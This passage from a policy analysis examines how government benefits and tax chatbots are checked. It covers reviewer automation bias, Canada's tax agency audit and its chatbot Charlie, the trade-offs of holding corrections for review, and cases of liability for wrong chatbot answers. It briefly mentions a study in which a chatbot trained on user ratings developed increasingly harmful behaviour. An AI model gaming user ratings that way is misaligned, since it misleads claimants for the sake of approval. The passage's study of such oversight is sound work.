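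Ratings can safely do more if experts first restrict the choices. The benefits expert could approve two versions of the earnings answer, both including "full-time" and the limit, and the agency could then keep the one that users find clearer. Users are able to judge clarity, and whichever version they prefer would still include the "full-time" condition.

### A trial that could settle the matter

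None of these studies measured whether a government chatbot gives more or fewer correct answers after it learns from its users' ratings. An agency could find out by comparing three versions of the same chatbot: one left unchanged, one trained directly on users' ratings, and one trained on experts' labels for the same conversations.

To avoid putting claimants at risk, the agency should first test all three versions on new questions without showing the answers to the public. Experts who don't know which version wrote an answer would mark whether it was correct and complete, and ordinary users would separately judge whether it was clear. If neither trained version made more serious mistakes than the unchanged one, the agency could assign users to the three versions at random. It would then collect new ratings and repeat the training several times, because the harmful behaviour that Williams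 and colleagues observed became more extreme over successive rounds of training.

Experts would need to mark about 2,200 conversations from each version for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 5% to 7%. At six minutes per conversation, marking all three versions would take about 660 hours. The trial would also need extra conversations from groups whose results an average could hide, such as part-time students and claimants who write in a second language. If these people consented, the agency could check some months later whether they had reported their wages correctly.

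If the version trained directly on ratings made no more mistakes than the one with expert labels, in any group and after several rounds, the agency could reasonably stop paying experts to label every example. If users preferred the version trained on ratings but experts found more mistakes in it, the agency should use ratings only to choose which answers staff review.

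## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Every way of reviewing a government chatbot depends on somebody noticing that an answer is wrong. An expert has to notice that a stored answer about summer wages leaves out "full-time", and an auditor has to notice the same omission in a conversation from last week. People often miss such errors, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

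### Green's argument and the replies to it

The most direct challenge to relying on reviewers is *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on such oversight. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others require that staff be free to depart from the machine's recommendation, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight.

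Green thinks all three approaches fail. An official who approves everything without reading it satisfies a ban on fully automated decisions. Officials who use their own judgement often use it badly. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were, while American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant. Policies that require meaningful oversight don't define it. They usually call for people to understand the system's output, but in several studies explaining the output made people trust wrong recommendations more.

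Automation bias can cause errors of omission and errors of commission. At the invented benefits agency, a reviewer might make an error of omission by ignoring a bad conversation because the automated judge hadn't flagged it. She might make an error of commission by approving a draft that leaves out "full-time" even though the rule is open on her screen.

Green's second complaint is that if people can't oversee an algorithm well, requiring them to do so makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. When the system harms someone, the blame falls on the front-line worker who approved the output rather than the managers who chose the system. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the case for the algorithm before agencies could use it.

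Much of this evidence concerns predictions whose answers nobody can look up, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A benefits officer, however, can look up whether part-time students must report their wages. Green also uses "human oversight" only for judgements about a particular decision as the algorithm makes it. The criticism therefore applies most directly to staff approval of live answers, and less directly to release approval and audits. The article also includes some contrary evidence from Allegheny County, in the United States, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

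Later writers have mostly accepted the evidence and asked what would make oversight work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that the debate has neglected the question of when oversight is effective. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) agrees that the mere presence of a reviewer can create an "illusion of control". It calls for ways to evaluate and monitor how well oversight works, but warns that legal requirements are hard to turn into tests. I think these replies are closer to Green's position than they first appear, because Green also wants evidence about each particular form of oversight. An agency that runs a chatbot can collect that evidence more easily than a court can, because most of the questions people ask the chatbot have right answers.

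### What people do when the machine is wrong

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered difficult questions with a language model's help. When the model gave an answer with no explanation or sources, they agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones. They were also more confident when the model was wrong, and spent less time on those questions, an average of 53 seconds compared with 63.

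The 78% miss rate may not be typical, because the researchers deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot. They think this is why the wrong answers seemed more plausible. But a good chatbot's remaining mistakes may well be about rules that people find hard too.

Errors are also harder to catch when they are close to the right answer. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), participants chose which legal provision applied to illegal online content, with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Their odds of answering correctly were about ten times higher (95% confidence interval about 4 to 28) when the system's mistake was well outside the scope of the case than when it was a near miss. A benefits reviewer would probably notice an answer about student loans at once, but "You can leave out your wages from July and August" is a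 near miss for a part-time student and much easier to accept.

The form of help made a large difference in the same experiment. Some participants received a conventional explanation of the system's choice. Others received "evaluative" help, which generally sets out the evidence for and against several options instead of justifying one. When the system was wrong, participants given the conventional explanation chose correctly in 46% of 150 trials, while those given evaluative help chose correctly in 74% of 150.

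*Confirmation bias* (2025) has similar findings. Participants who judged a language model's answers were no more accurate overall than the model alone. But those who saw arguments for both possible answers did better than others when the model was wrong. In 40 cases, people who questioned the model got it to contradict itself, worked out the right answer from its replies, or both. The model was an early version of the one used in ChatGPT, and a newer one might argue for a wrong answer more consistently.

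The experiment closest to a benefits agency's work is in *LLMs in social services*, by Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026). They asked caseworkers at American non-profits questions about food benefits and varied whether the chatbot's suggestions were right or wrong. *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's summary of the evaluation, reports that the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the most difficult cases. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports that newer staff benefited most.

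An average improvement like this can hide poor checking. Suppose caseworkers answer 50 of 100 questions correctly on their own, and 70 with a chatbot that answers 80 correctly. That is a 40% improvement, but they might have accepted all 20 of the chatbot's wrong suggestions. An agency needs their score on just those 20 questions to judge how well they catch errors.

### How well Canada's tax agency checked its own staff

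The evidence so far comes from experiments, but the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (October 2025) examined a real government agency's checks. The auditors made 167 test calls, 150 to the general enquiry lines and 17 to a line for northern Canada. Staff gave accurate answers to 17% of general questions about individual taxes, 56% of those about benefits and 54% of those about business taxes. Their answers were complete for 17%, 33% and 31% of these questions, respectively.

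The Canada Revenue Agency objected to the 17% figure. Its *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) points out that the figure comes from 50 calls, and that general enquiries make up only about a fifth of all calls. The agency's own reviewers listen to more than 100,000 recordings a year and had found staff accurate 92% of the time. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence* (2026), the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, compared the 50 test calls with the 32 million that the agency receives each year.

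The margin of error for 50 calls is about ten percentage points, however many calls the agency receives, so chance could not plausibly turn a true rate of 90% into 17%. But Champagne was right that the two methods measured different things. In the recordings of real calls that the auditors listened to, staff accurately answered 93% of questions about a person's own tax account and 98% of questions about their benefits. They also answered general questions about individual taxes more accurately than in the test calls, getting 50% right, though few of the recordings were of such questions.

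Answering a call is also harder than checking a draft. An agent must work out what the caller means and find the rule while the caller waits, whereas a reviewer has the draft and perhaps the source in front of her. An agent who gives a wrong answer on the phone might still recognise the error when comparing that answer with the official text. The 17% therefore doesn't measure the share of a chatbot's errors that these agents would catch, but it is a reason for concern if they become the reviewers. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) quotes specialists who thought it risky for the agency to turn to AI when its own staff struggled to give accurate information.

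The auditors also checked 51 of the agency's own evaluations of recorded calls.

| Subject | Calls the agency rated accurate and complete | Calls the auditors found accurate | Calls the auditors found complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 87% | 84% | 74% |
| Benefits | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Business taxes | 100% | 90% | 50% |

On individual taxes, the agency's evaluators found fault with 13% of calls, while the auditors found 26% incomplete, so the evaluators caught at most half of the incomplete calls. They also caught at most half on benefits and none on business taxes. The samples are tiny, and the percentages would fit 31 calls about individual taxes and ten in each of the other groups. Even so, the evaluators were trained and could replay a recording of each call, and the agency reported spending over 130,000 hours on about 132,000 evaluations, roughly an hour on each.

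They were much better at noticing false statements than missing ones, which suggests that a reviewer may not notice a missing "full-time". In one case, an evaluator marked a call as accurate after assessing only one of the agent's answers, and the others were wrong. The auditors also found that when evaluators did identify misinformation, nobody corrected it with the caller.

### Six questions for Charlie

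The same audit tested Charlie, the agency's scripted chatbot, on six questions, two from each subject. Charlie got two right, while other public AI tools got five. Based on this test, newspapers reported that Charlie was wrong 66% of the time.

Six questions are too few to support that figure. Even if they were a random sample of what people ask, Charlie's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%, and the other tools' from 36% to nearly 100%. But they weren't a random sample. The Auditor General, Karen Hogan, explained in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament* that Charlie held only general information about personal income tax, so it struggled with business taxes. As many as four of the six questions may have been on topics nobody had prepared it to answer. The test showed that Charlie had large gaps, but it could not measure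 Charlie's error rate.

The agency's own figure was better but still poor. It once measured Charlie's accuracy at 70%, according to *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025). In November 2025 it replaced the scripted version with one that uses a language model, which scored "approximately 90%" in tests before release. The agency was also expanding the chatbot's sources from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000 (Canada Revenue Agency, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)*, 2025), so the pre-release score may not describe later answers.

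The agency told Parliament that it couldn't determine precisely how many questions the new chatbot had answered correctly without reviewing every transcript. It didn't need a precise number, because marking about 865 random answers would have given the accuracy to within two percentage points. At six minutes each, that would have taken 86 hours. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports that the chatbot handled more than 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026, but gives no accuracy figure. If the 90% accuracy rate held, about 66,000 of the answers were wrong.

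### When review makes answers worse

Suppose 10% of the benefits agency's drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. Four of every 100 drafts would still be wrong when users read them. At 30,000 answers a day, reviewers would approve 1,200 wrong answers daily.

Reviewers can also spoil good drafts. For example, a reviewer who misremembers the earnings rule may delete a correct condition. The share of answers that are wrong after review is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *d* is the share of errors that reviewers correct, and *s* is the share of good drafts that they spoil. The table assumes that reviewers correct 60% of errors and spoil 2% of good drafts.

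| Wrong before review | Errors that reviewers miss | Good drafts that they spoil | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The reviewers are equally good in every row, but in the last row users would get fewer wrong answers without review. At these rates, review adds more errors than it removes when fewer than about 3.2% of drafts are wrong. The measured accuracy of Canada's AI Answers reached 96.7%, an error rate of 3.3%, so it is already close to that point.

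An agency with a good chatbot may still have reason to keep its reviewers, because some errors do more harm than others. Reviewers who spoil some wording but catch most of the mistakes that would lose someone a month's benefit are well worth having. Rejecting a good draft is also less harmful than rewriting it badly, because the adviser can look up the answer. But an agency can't assume that review improves the answers. It has to measure *d* and *s*, and the published results for Caddy, the advisers' drafting tool, include neither.

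### What helps reviewers notice mistakes

The easiest improvement is to show reviewers the source passage beside the draft. On the Canadian test calls, which averaged 17.3 minutes, agents kept the auditors on hold for an average of 4.6 minutes while they searched for information or transferred the call. A reviewer who already has the rule can spend that time comparing it with the draft. This is evidence that reviewers would save time, but not that they would catch more errors. Links alone may do harm. In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators relied on surface features such as formality and the number of citations, so a wrong draft with five links might look better than a correct one with a single link. The agency should show the relevant sentence itself. The reviewer also needs a quick way to search for other pages, because the software may fetch the wrong rule. If it fetches the rule for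 the self-employed when the question is about an employee, the draft will match the passage but still be wrong.

Reviewers can also form a judgement before they see the draft. The benefits reviewer would read the student's question and the rule, write down "full-time only, July and August, below the limit", and then open the draft. This is meant to reduce anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made decisions about defendants awaiting trial, some with an algorithm's risk score and some without. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and people anchored on it. The benefit of judging first is inferred from results like this one and supported by the two experiments in which people did better after seeing the case for more than one answer.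 Judging first takes longer, so the agency might require it only for answers about money, deadlines and duties to report.

Planted errors, drafts that managers know to be wrong, are mainly for measuring how often reviewers catch mistakes. The agency needs about 92 of them to measure a detection rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points, which would take 12 working days if 2% of a reviewer's 390 daily drafts were planted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends using known-wrong cases in training. But Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify, so the agency shouldn't expect too much from a course.

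The planted errors have to resemble real ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested software reviewers, not people, by inserting errors such as changed numbers, overstated claims and reversed conclusions into scientific papers. A benefits agency could use the same method by changing the limit in a draft, removing "full-time", or writing that a student over the limit need only report the excess. It could get new cases from a collection like *SNAP scenarios*, the questions from the caseworker experiment, which lists the details of a case that can change without changing the correct answer. The software must stop any planted draft that a reviewer approves from reaching a claimant. The agency should also plant difficult but correct drafts to measure how many good answers reviewers spoil.

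A second reviewer helps less than one might expect because reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If two reviewers each caught 60% of errors independently, together they would catch 84%. But suppose half the errors are obvious and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other half are near misses and each catches 30%. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall, but together they catch only 75%, assuming they work independently within each half.

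Two reviewers also introduce errors into more correct drafts than one does if either can change the text alone. If 10% of drafts are wrong and each reviewer has a 2% chance of introducing an error into a correct one, about 6.1% of answers would be wrong after both reviews, slightly more than after one. The agency should therefore send the reviewers' disagreements to an expert. In *SNAP scenarios*, at least two auditors reviewed every answer. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026) says that several evaluators assess each phone agent and that team leaders don't assess their own teams. Both practices are sensible, but neither source measures how many more errors they catch.

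Comparing two reviewers' marks also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. If each reviewer finds 60 errors and 45 are the same, the estimated total is 60 × 60 / 45, or 80. Together they found 75, so they seem to have missed five. This method assumes that one reviewer's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other found it. That assumption fails in the example with obvious errors and near misses, where 100 errors would produce the same figures and the reviewers would have missed 25. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum, and planted near misses are a useful check on it.

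Capping reviewers' workload can help stop approval from becoming a formality, but managers can undo this by rewarding speed. At the Canadian tax agency, call times and keeping to a schedule made up 45% of a phone agent's performance score, while complete and accurate answers made up 9%. Hogan blamed the inaccurate answers partly on how the agency evaluated its agents. However, more time doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors. The agency's evaluators had about an hour for each call and still missed many incomplete answers.

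Reviewers also need the authority to reject a draft without harming their careers. Authority alone does not make their decisions accurate, since the judges in Green's review had it and often used it badly. Reviewers should also learn soon after each rejection whether it was right. The planted drafts make this possible.

### What an agency should publish

The benefits agency could publish reviewers' results every three months, because the statement "staff review all answers" gives the public almost no information. For example, it could report that reviewers caught 144 of 240 planted errors (60%), but only 32 of the 80 near misses (40%), and that they spoiled 12 of 600 good drafts (2%). It could also report that experts who hadn't seen the reviewers' decisions checked 1,200 random answers that had passed review and found 70 wrong (5.8%). The agency should add the time reviewers spent on each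 draft, and give separate figures for serious errors and for groups such as part-time students.

The last figure matters most to the public because it measures errors in the answers users received. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch helps to explain it. If reviewers catch nearly all the planted errors but many answers are still wrong after review, the planted errors are probably too easy to spot.

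Agencies don't always have trustworthy figures to publish. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that an inspector general found the data on the US tax agency's chatbots too unreliable to show whether they were working well. Agencies may also change what they count as accurate. *It's the first tax season since the CRA revamped its services* (CFJC Today, 2026) reports that the Canadian tax agency has adjusted its accuracy standards since the audit. The new standards may be better, but nobody can compare the figures from before and after the change unless the agency scores the same sample under both.

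## Does waiting for review cost the public more than it saves?

Even good review takes time, and people keep asking questions in the meantime. They may wait seconds for software to check an answer, or minutes or hours for a staff member to do it. A correction may take days to reach them, and until then the chatbot keeps giving them the old answer, so they don't know they are waiting for a new one.

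### Seconds before an answer

GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, according to the Government Digital Service (GDS). GDS puts accuracy ahead of speed and has found that the latest models are more powerful but slower. Users found the wait acceptable, though they were more satisfied with faster answers in tests.

The team is also considering streaming, in which the start of an answer appears while the model is still writing the rest. Users liked it in tests, but the team would first have to redesign some of its safety checks. With streaming, a student could read "You can leave out your summer wages" before any check had detected that the condition "if you study full-time" was missing.

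A short wait may improve people's opinion of an answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues had 240 people do writing or advice tasks with a language model that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply. The length of the wait did not significantly affect how often people asked for help. People who waited two seconds found the replies less thoughtful than those who waited longer did, although the same model wrote them all. Many who noticed a delay assumed the model was thinking, while others suspected a technical fault, mostly after the longest waits. By contrast, *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that people judged slower agents less competent and were less willing to talk to them again.

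At the invented benefits agency, a check that added two seconds to each of 30,000 daily answers would add about 17 hours a day to the public's total waiting time. If it stopped 30 wrong answers a day, that would be about 33 minutes of waiting for each wrong answer stopped, spread over 1,000 answers. That delay is small compared with the harm prevented if any of the wrong answers concerned a month's benefit.

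### Minutes or hours before a member of staff

People lose much more time waiting for staff. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that people who reached an agent at the country's tax agency in 2024–25 had waited an average of 31 minutes, twice as long as a year earlier. The agency answered only 18% of calls within its 15-minute standard, down from 49%, and about 12% of callers waited over an hour. Calls had risen by 30% in a year, while the number of agents had fallen by 22%.

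The average covers only calls that agents answered, which were 32% of the 32.2 million calls. Another 24% ended when the caller hung up, and 44% ended in the automated phone service. That 44% includes most of the 8.6 million calls that the agency sent to a recorded menu without offering an agent. Callers also received no updates on their place in the queue, so they could not easily judge whether to keep waiting.

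Many people who don't get through try again. The Canada Revenue Agency reports that 16 to 17 million callers make 25 to 32 million calls to it a year, and acknowledges that high demand has led many of them to call repeatedly. Some of those calls would have been about separate problems. But repeat calls lengthen the queue, so a shortage of staff can produce more calls as well as longer waits.

The service has since improved, though the new figures are hard to compare with the old ones. After adding about 1,250 agents in autumn 2025, the agency raised the share of "unique callers" it answered from 35% to over 70%. The share averaged over 75% between 23 February and 30 April 2026, and Canada Revenue Agency's *Continuous service improvement at the CRA* gives 79% for the period ending 12 June. A unique caller is a phone number that called at least once in a given week, so someone who calls on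 four days and gets through on the last counts as answered, however long they waited.

The Taxpayers' Ombudsperson, who handles complaints about the agency, objects to this measure in *Service Improvement Request* and asks the agency to publish average waits, abandoned calls and calls redirected to automated services. Redirecting calls can make waiting times look short. CFJC Today reports that the agency aims to keep waits under 30 minutes and has a team that diverts calls to the phone menu when waits would be longer. The ombudsperson's *Annual Report 2025–2026* describes increased use of this practice. Niari (2026), in *Ombudsperson flags rising frustration with CRA services in new report*, reports that complaints rose by 27% that year to 3,558 and were most often about contact centres.

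A chatbot can spare people this wait. Some participants in the GOV.UK Chat pilots reported that it had saved them a phone call. If an agency withholds an answer, some of those people will join the queue instead.

### Days before a correction

Governments have published little about how long corrections to their chatbots wait for approval. The best evidence comes from Wikipedia, where several language editions hold edits by new or anonymous contributors until a trusted volunteer approves them. Readers see the last approved version in the meantime.

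*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 editions in the 12 months before and after they adopted this system. The monthly number of edits that readers could see and that were later reversed fell at once by about 1.3 standard deviations, a large drop compared with its usual variation. The system's side effects were moderate at most, although the researchers had expected it to discourage contributors.

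Even so, waits became very long in some editions. Tran (2024), in *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation*, found that the median wait for pages with edits awaiting review was two hours in the German and Polish editions, almost two weeks in the Russian one and 27 days in the Ukrainian one. These figures overstate the wait for a typical edit, because edits that volunteers approve within minutes are rarely in the queue when someone measures it. But they show that much the same rule can cause short or very long delays. Tran's interviewees blamed the backlogs on a shortage of reviewers.

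In a backlog, one unreviewed edit can also delay others. If a trusted editor changes a page that already has a pending edit, readers don't see the new change until someone has reviewed the earlier one. The benefits agency would have the same problem if an urgent correction to the earnings limit had to wait for staff to review an earlier proposal to simplify the wording. It should let staff release the correction separately.

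Faster drafting doesn't remove the delay from review. On the social network X, volunteers write Community Notes to correct misleading posts, and a note becomes public only after enough other volunteers have rated it helpful. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health. The first note took a median of 10.4 hours, and a verdict took another 7.2. Almost 88% of notes never received enough ratings for a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026) found that writing the note took less time, between six and seven hours, but the wait for a verdict was still about as long. An agency whose software drafts corrections in seconds will still have to wait for an expert to check them.

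A late correction also helps fewer people. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that the later a note appeared on a post, the less it reduced sharing. A post attracts much of its attention early, whereas questions about an established benefit rule arrive fairly steadily, so each day of delay affects about the same number of people. A new rule is more like a post. If 3,000 people ask about a new earnings limit on the day the government announces it, and 200 a day ask after that, a correction that arrives a day late misses the first 3,000.

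### When a one-day hold pays

The agency can compare the harm from waiting with the harm from releasing a bad change by calculating exposure:

exposure = people asking per day × share answered wrongly × days until the fix

Suppose 200 people ask the chatbot about earnings each day. If the agency releases a change that is wrong for 30% of them, and staff take five days to find and fix it, 300 people (200 × 0.3 × 5) will get a wrong answer. If instead the old answer is wrong for everyone and the proposed correction is right, holding the correction for one day of review means 200 people will get the old wrong answer.

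A one-day hold prevents more wrong answers than it causes only if more than 40% of proposed corrections are bad. Suppose 40 of 100 proposals would replace a right answer with the faulty one described above. If the agency released all 100 at once, the 40 bad ones would mislead 12,000 people (40 × 300). If it held each for a day and reviewers caught all the bad ones, the delay to the 60 good ones would also leave 12,000 people with a wrong answer (60 × 200).

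This result depends heavily on the assumptions. Under the current ones, it looks like a strong case against review, because it would be surprising if 40% of a competent team's corrections were bad. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Situation | People protected by holding a bad change | People left with a wrong answer by holding a good one | The hold pays if the share of bad changes is above |
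|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 300 | 200 | 40% |
| The old answer was wrong for one person in ten | 300 | 20 | 6% |
| The old answer was right and the change only makes it clearer | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Staff would find a bad change within a day | 60 | 200 | 77% |
| Staff would take four weeks to find it | 1,680 | 200 | 11% |
| Reviewers catch only 60% of bad changes | 180 | 200 | 53% |
| The hold lasts a week | 300 | 1,400 | 82% |

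Whether review is worth the wait depends mostly on how wrong the old answer was. The old earnings answer was wrong only for full-time students with low summer wages, so holding its correction for a day did little harm. The hold would be worthwhile even if only one proposal in 15 were bad.

The 40% figure also depends on bad drafts replacing right answers. Sometimes the old answer and the draft are both wrong, and the reviewer has to write a third. When the old answer is wrong, 200 people get it during the hold whether the draft is good or bad, so holding a bad draft spares only 100 people a wrong answer instead of 300. If every old answer were wrong for everyone, more than two-thirds of the drafts would have to be bad for a one-day hold to reduce the number of people who get wrong answers.

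Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose the old answer makes full-time students report wages they could have left out, which costs each of them $50 in time and delayed payments. The bad change tells part-time students to leave out their wages, and each later has to repay $400. Even if the old answer affects all 200 people a day, the hold is now worthwhile when more than 8% of proposals are bad. If instead the old answer costs each person $400 and the bad change costs $50, that threshold rises to 84%, and the agency should release the correction immediately.

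The agency can estimate its own share of bad changes from its record of rejections. It should also check how much of the hold is spent on review. An expert needed two hours to check the earnings answer, and if questions arrive evenly over a ten-hour day, only 40 people ask about earnings in that time. With a two-hour hold, the break-even falls from 40% to 12%. Most of the harm from a one-day hold comes from the time a correction waits for someone to open it.

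### Withdraw at once, release new wording later

The calculation so far covers only two choices, keeping the old answer during the review or replacing it without one. The agency can also switch off the topic immediately, so that people get the official page and the offer of an adviser instead of the old answer until an expert approves the new wording.

This arrangement works because removing an answer is less risky than writing one. A withdrawal cannot mislead a part-time student into leaving out her wages, and staff can reverse it as soon as an expert confirms that the answer was right. Suppose all 200 people who ask during a one-day withdrawal get a correct answer from an adviser, at $8 each. The withdrawal then costs $1,600. A bad change that misled 300 people would cost them $400 each, or $120,000 in total. Withdrawing the answer and holding the new wording is therefore cheaper than immediate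 release if more than 1.3% of new drafts are bad.

If staff delete only the stored text, the model may produce the same wrong answer from another page. After switching off the topic, staff should ask the chatbot the question in several ways to check that the wrong answer is gone. If the official page is also wrong, it needs a correction or a warning before the chatbot sends anyone there.

Advisers will sometimes withdraw an answer needlessly, either because they misremember a rule and the answer is correct, or because its error does little harm. The old earnings answer was wrong for about 20 people a day and cost them $50 each. That total of $1,000 a day is less than the $1,600 cost of withdrawing the answer from everyone. Only about 40 of the 200 people who ask about earnings each day are students. If the chatbot asked people whether they were students and withdrew the answer only from those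 who were, the cost of withdrawal would fall to $320 a day.

The agency should let staff withdraw an answer on suspicion when a mistake would be serious, but require stronger evidence when it would be minor. It should not withdraw answers automatically when users complain, because a few hundred organised people could then remove any answer they disliked. An expert should have a deadline for deciding whether to restore each withdrawn answer, since a topic that nobody is responsible for could otherwise stay closed for months.

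The greater danger is that withdrawing answers will overload the phone lines. Suppose the benefits agency's advisers can take 1,000 calls a day and usually receive 950. If a withdrawal sends them another 200 a day, they will miss 150 calls on the first day. If everyone who can't get through calls again the next day, advisers will miss 300 calls on the second day and 750 on the fifth. They will also miss calls from people whose questions have nothing to do with earnings.

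People who get through by phone may not receive a better answer, as the Canadian auditors' test calls showed. Others may not get through at all. The Canada Revenue Agency encourages people to use its chatbot to free its phone lines for complex cases. If the chatbot declines a question because an answer has been withdrawn, the person might call, hear a recorded menu and end up back at the chatbot.

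The official page is therefore a better first fallback than the phone, as long as it is correct and clear. People who can't use the page could leave a number for an adviser to ring. In 2026 the Canadian agency tested a similar callback service for tax professionals, who could request a call through an online form instead of waiting on hold.

Withdrawing an answer is most dangerous when people must act that day. If the chatbot stops answering questions about appeal deadlines, someone may miss a deadline while looking for another source. The agency should prepare a short fallback text for each urgent subject and have an expert approve it in advance. If the law allows people to add details after they appeal, the text could say, "Check the date on your decision letter. If the deadline may be today, send your appeal now and add the details later." Staff could then replace a faulty answer within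 minutes without publishing anything unreviewed.

### Daily, weekly and risk-based release

An agency that holds new wording for approval has to decide how often to release it. The table compares three release schedules for a correction to the earnings answer, assuming that proposals arrive evenly and pass review in time for the next release.

| Schedule | Average wait | People who ask meanwhile | Main advantage | Main weakness |
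|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Half a day | 100 | Few changes go out together, so staff can quickly trace a new fault | Reviewers may rush to meet each day's deadline |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 700 | Staff have time to test all the changes together | A wrong payment rule waits as long as a misspelling |
| Risk-based | About four hours for serious errors, up to a week for minor ones | 80 for a serious error | Experts spend their time on the most harmful faults | Somebody may put a change in the wrong group |

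Releasing changes according to their risk suits the benefits agency best. English Wikipedia does something similar: its volunteers decided that they could not review edits to every article, so it now holds edits mainly on heavily vandalised pages. The agency could send any change that affects a number, date, condition or exception straight to an expert and release it as soon as it passes. Software can pick out many of these changes. Other text changes can wait for a weekly release, and a new model should wait until it has passed its tests, however long they take.

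No schedule will work for long if the agency has too few experts. Suppose eight serious corrections a week need a full check, but the expert has time for only five. After ten weeks, 30 will be waiting, and a new one will wait six weeks for its check. If the agency has left the old answers in place and they are wrong for everyone, 8,400 people will get a wrong answer while each new correction waits, and holding corrections for review will be worthwhile only if 97% of proposals are bad. If the agency has withdrawn the old answers, the chatbot will be unable to help with 30 subjects.

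## Who answers for a wrong answer, and what review does the law require?

Whatever checkpoint an agency chooses, some people will act on a wrong answer before anyone corrects it. Suppose the hypothetical benefits chatbot tells a part-time student to leave out her summer wages, and a year later the agency asks her to repay $400. She would be more likely to recover her loss if a company's chatbot had misinformed her.

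### Why Air Canada had to pay

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied on time, but Air Canada refused. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

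The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To win, a person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it negligently told them something untrue or misleading, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal answered that the chatbot is just part of the company's website, and that customers should not have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost, plus interest and fees.

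The ruling is less useful against a government. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship, which a benefits agency does not have with a claimant. Air Canada relied on contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal never had to decide whether a well-drafted term or a clear warning would have protected it. A small-claims tribunal's decision also does not bind other courts.

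### Why a government may not have to

The leading American case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), also concerned an earnings limit and an out-of-date text. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with impaired eyesight, received a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. He would lose the pension if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay in one year. Before Congress changed the rule in 1982, he would have lost it only if he earned that much two years in a row. When Richmond was offered overtime in 1986, he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist told him the old rule and gave him a 1981 form that also stated it. Richmond took the overtime and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

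The Court refused to order the government to pay Richmond. Under the US Constitution, money may leave the Treasury only as a statute allows, and the statute in this case denied him the payments. If wrong advice could bind the Treasury, officials could in effect rewrite the law by misstating it. Richmond could not sue for damages instead, because the law that lets people sue the federal government for its employees' wrongs excludes misrepresentation. The Court left open whether wrong advice could ever bind the government in a case that did not involve public money.

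The same reasoning would make it hard for the student to keep $400 that the law did not entitle her to, unless the benefit's own rules let the agency waive repayment. Legislatures can write such rules. In 1989 Congress decided that people who did not apply for certain Social Security payments because of misinformation would be treated as having applied on the day they were misinformed or the day they became eligible, whichever was later. But the provision covers misinformation from an "officer or employee", so a court might have to decide whether a chatbot counts as one.

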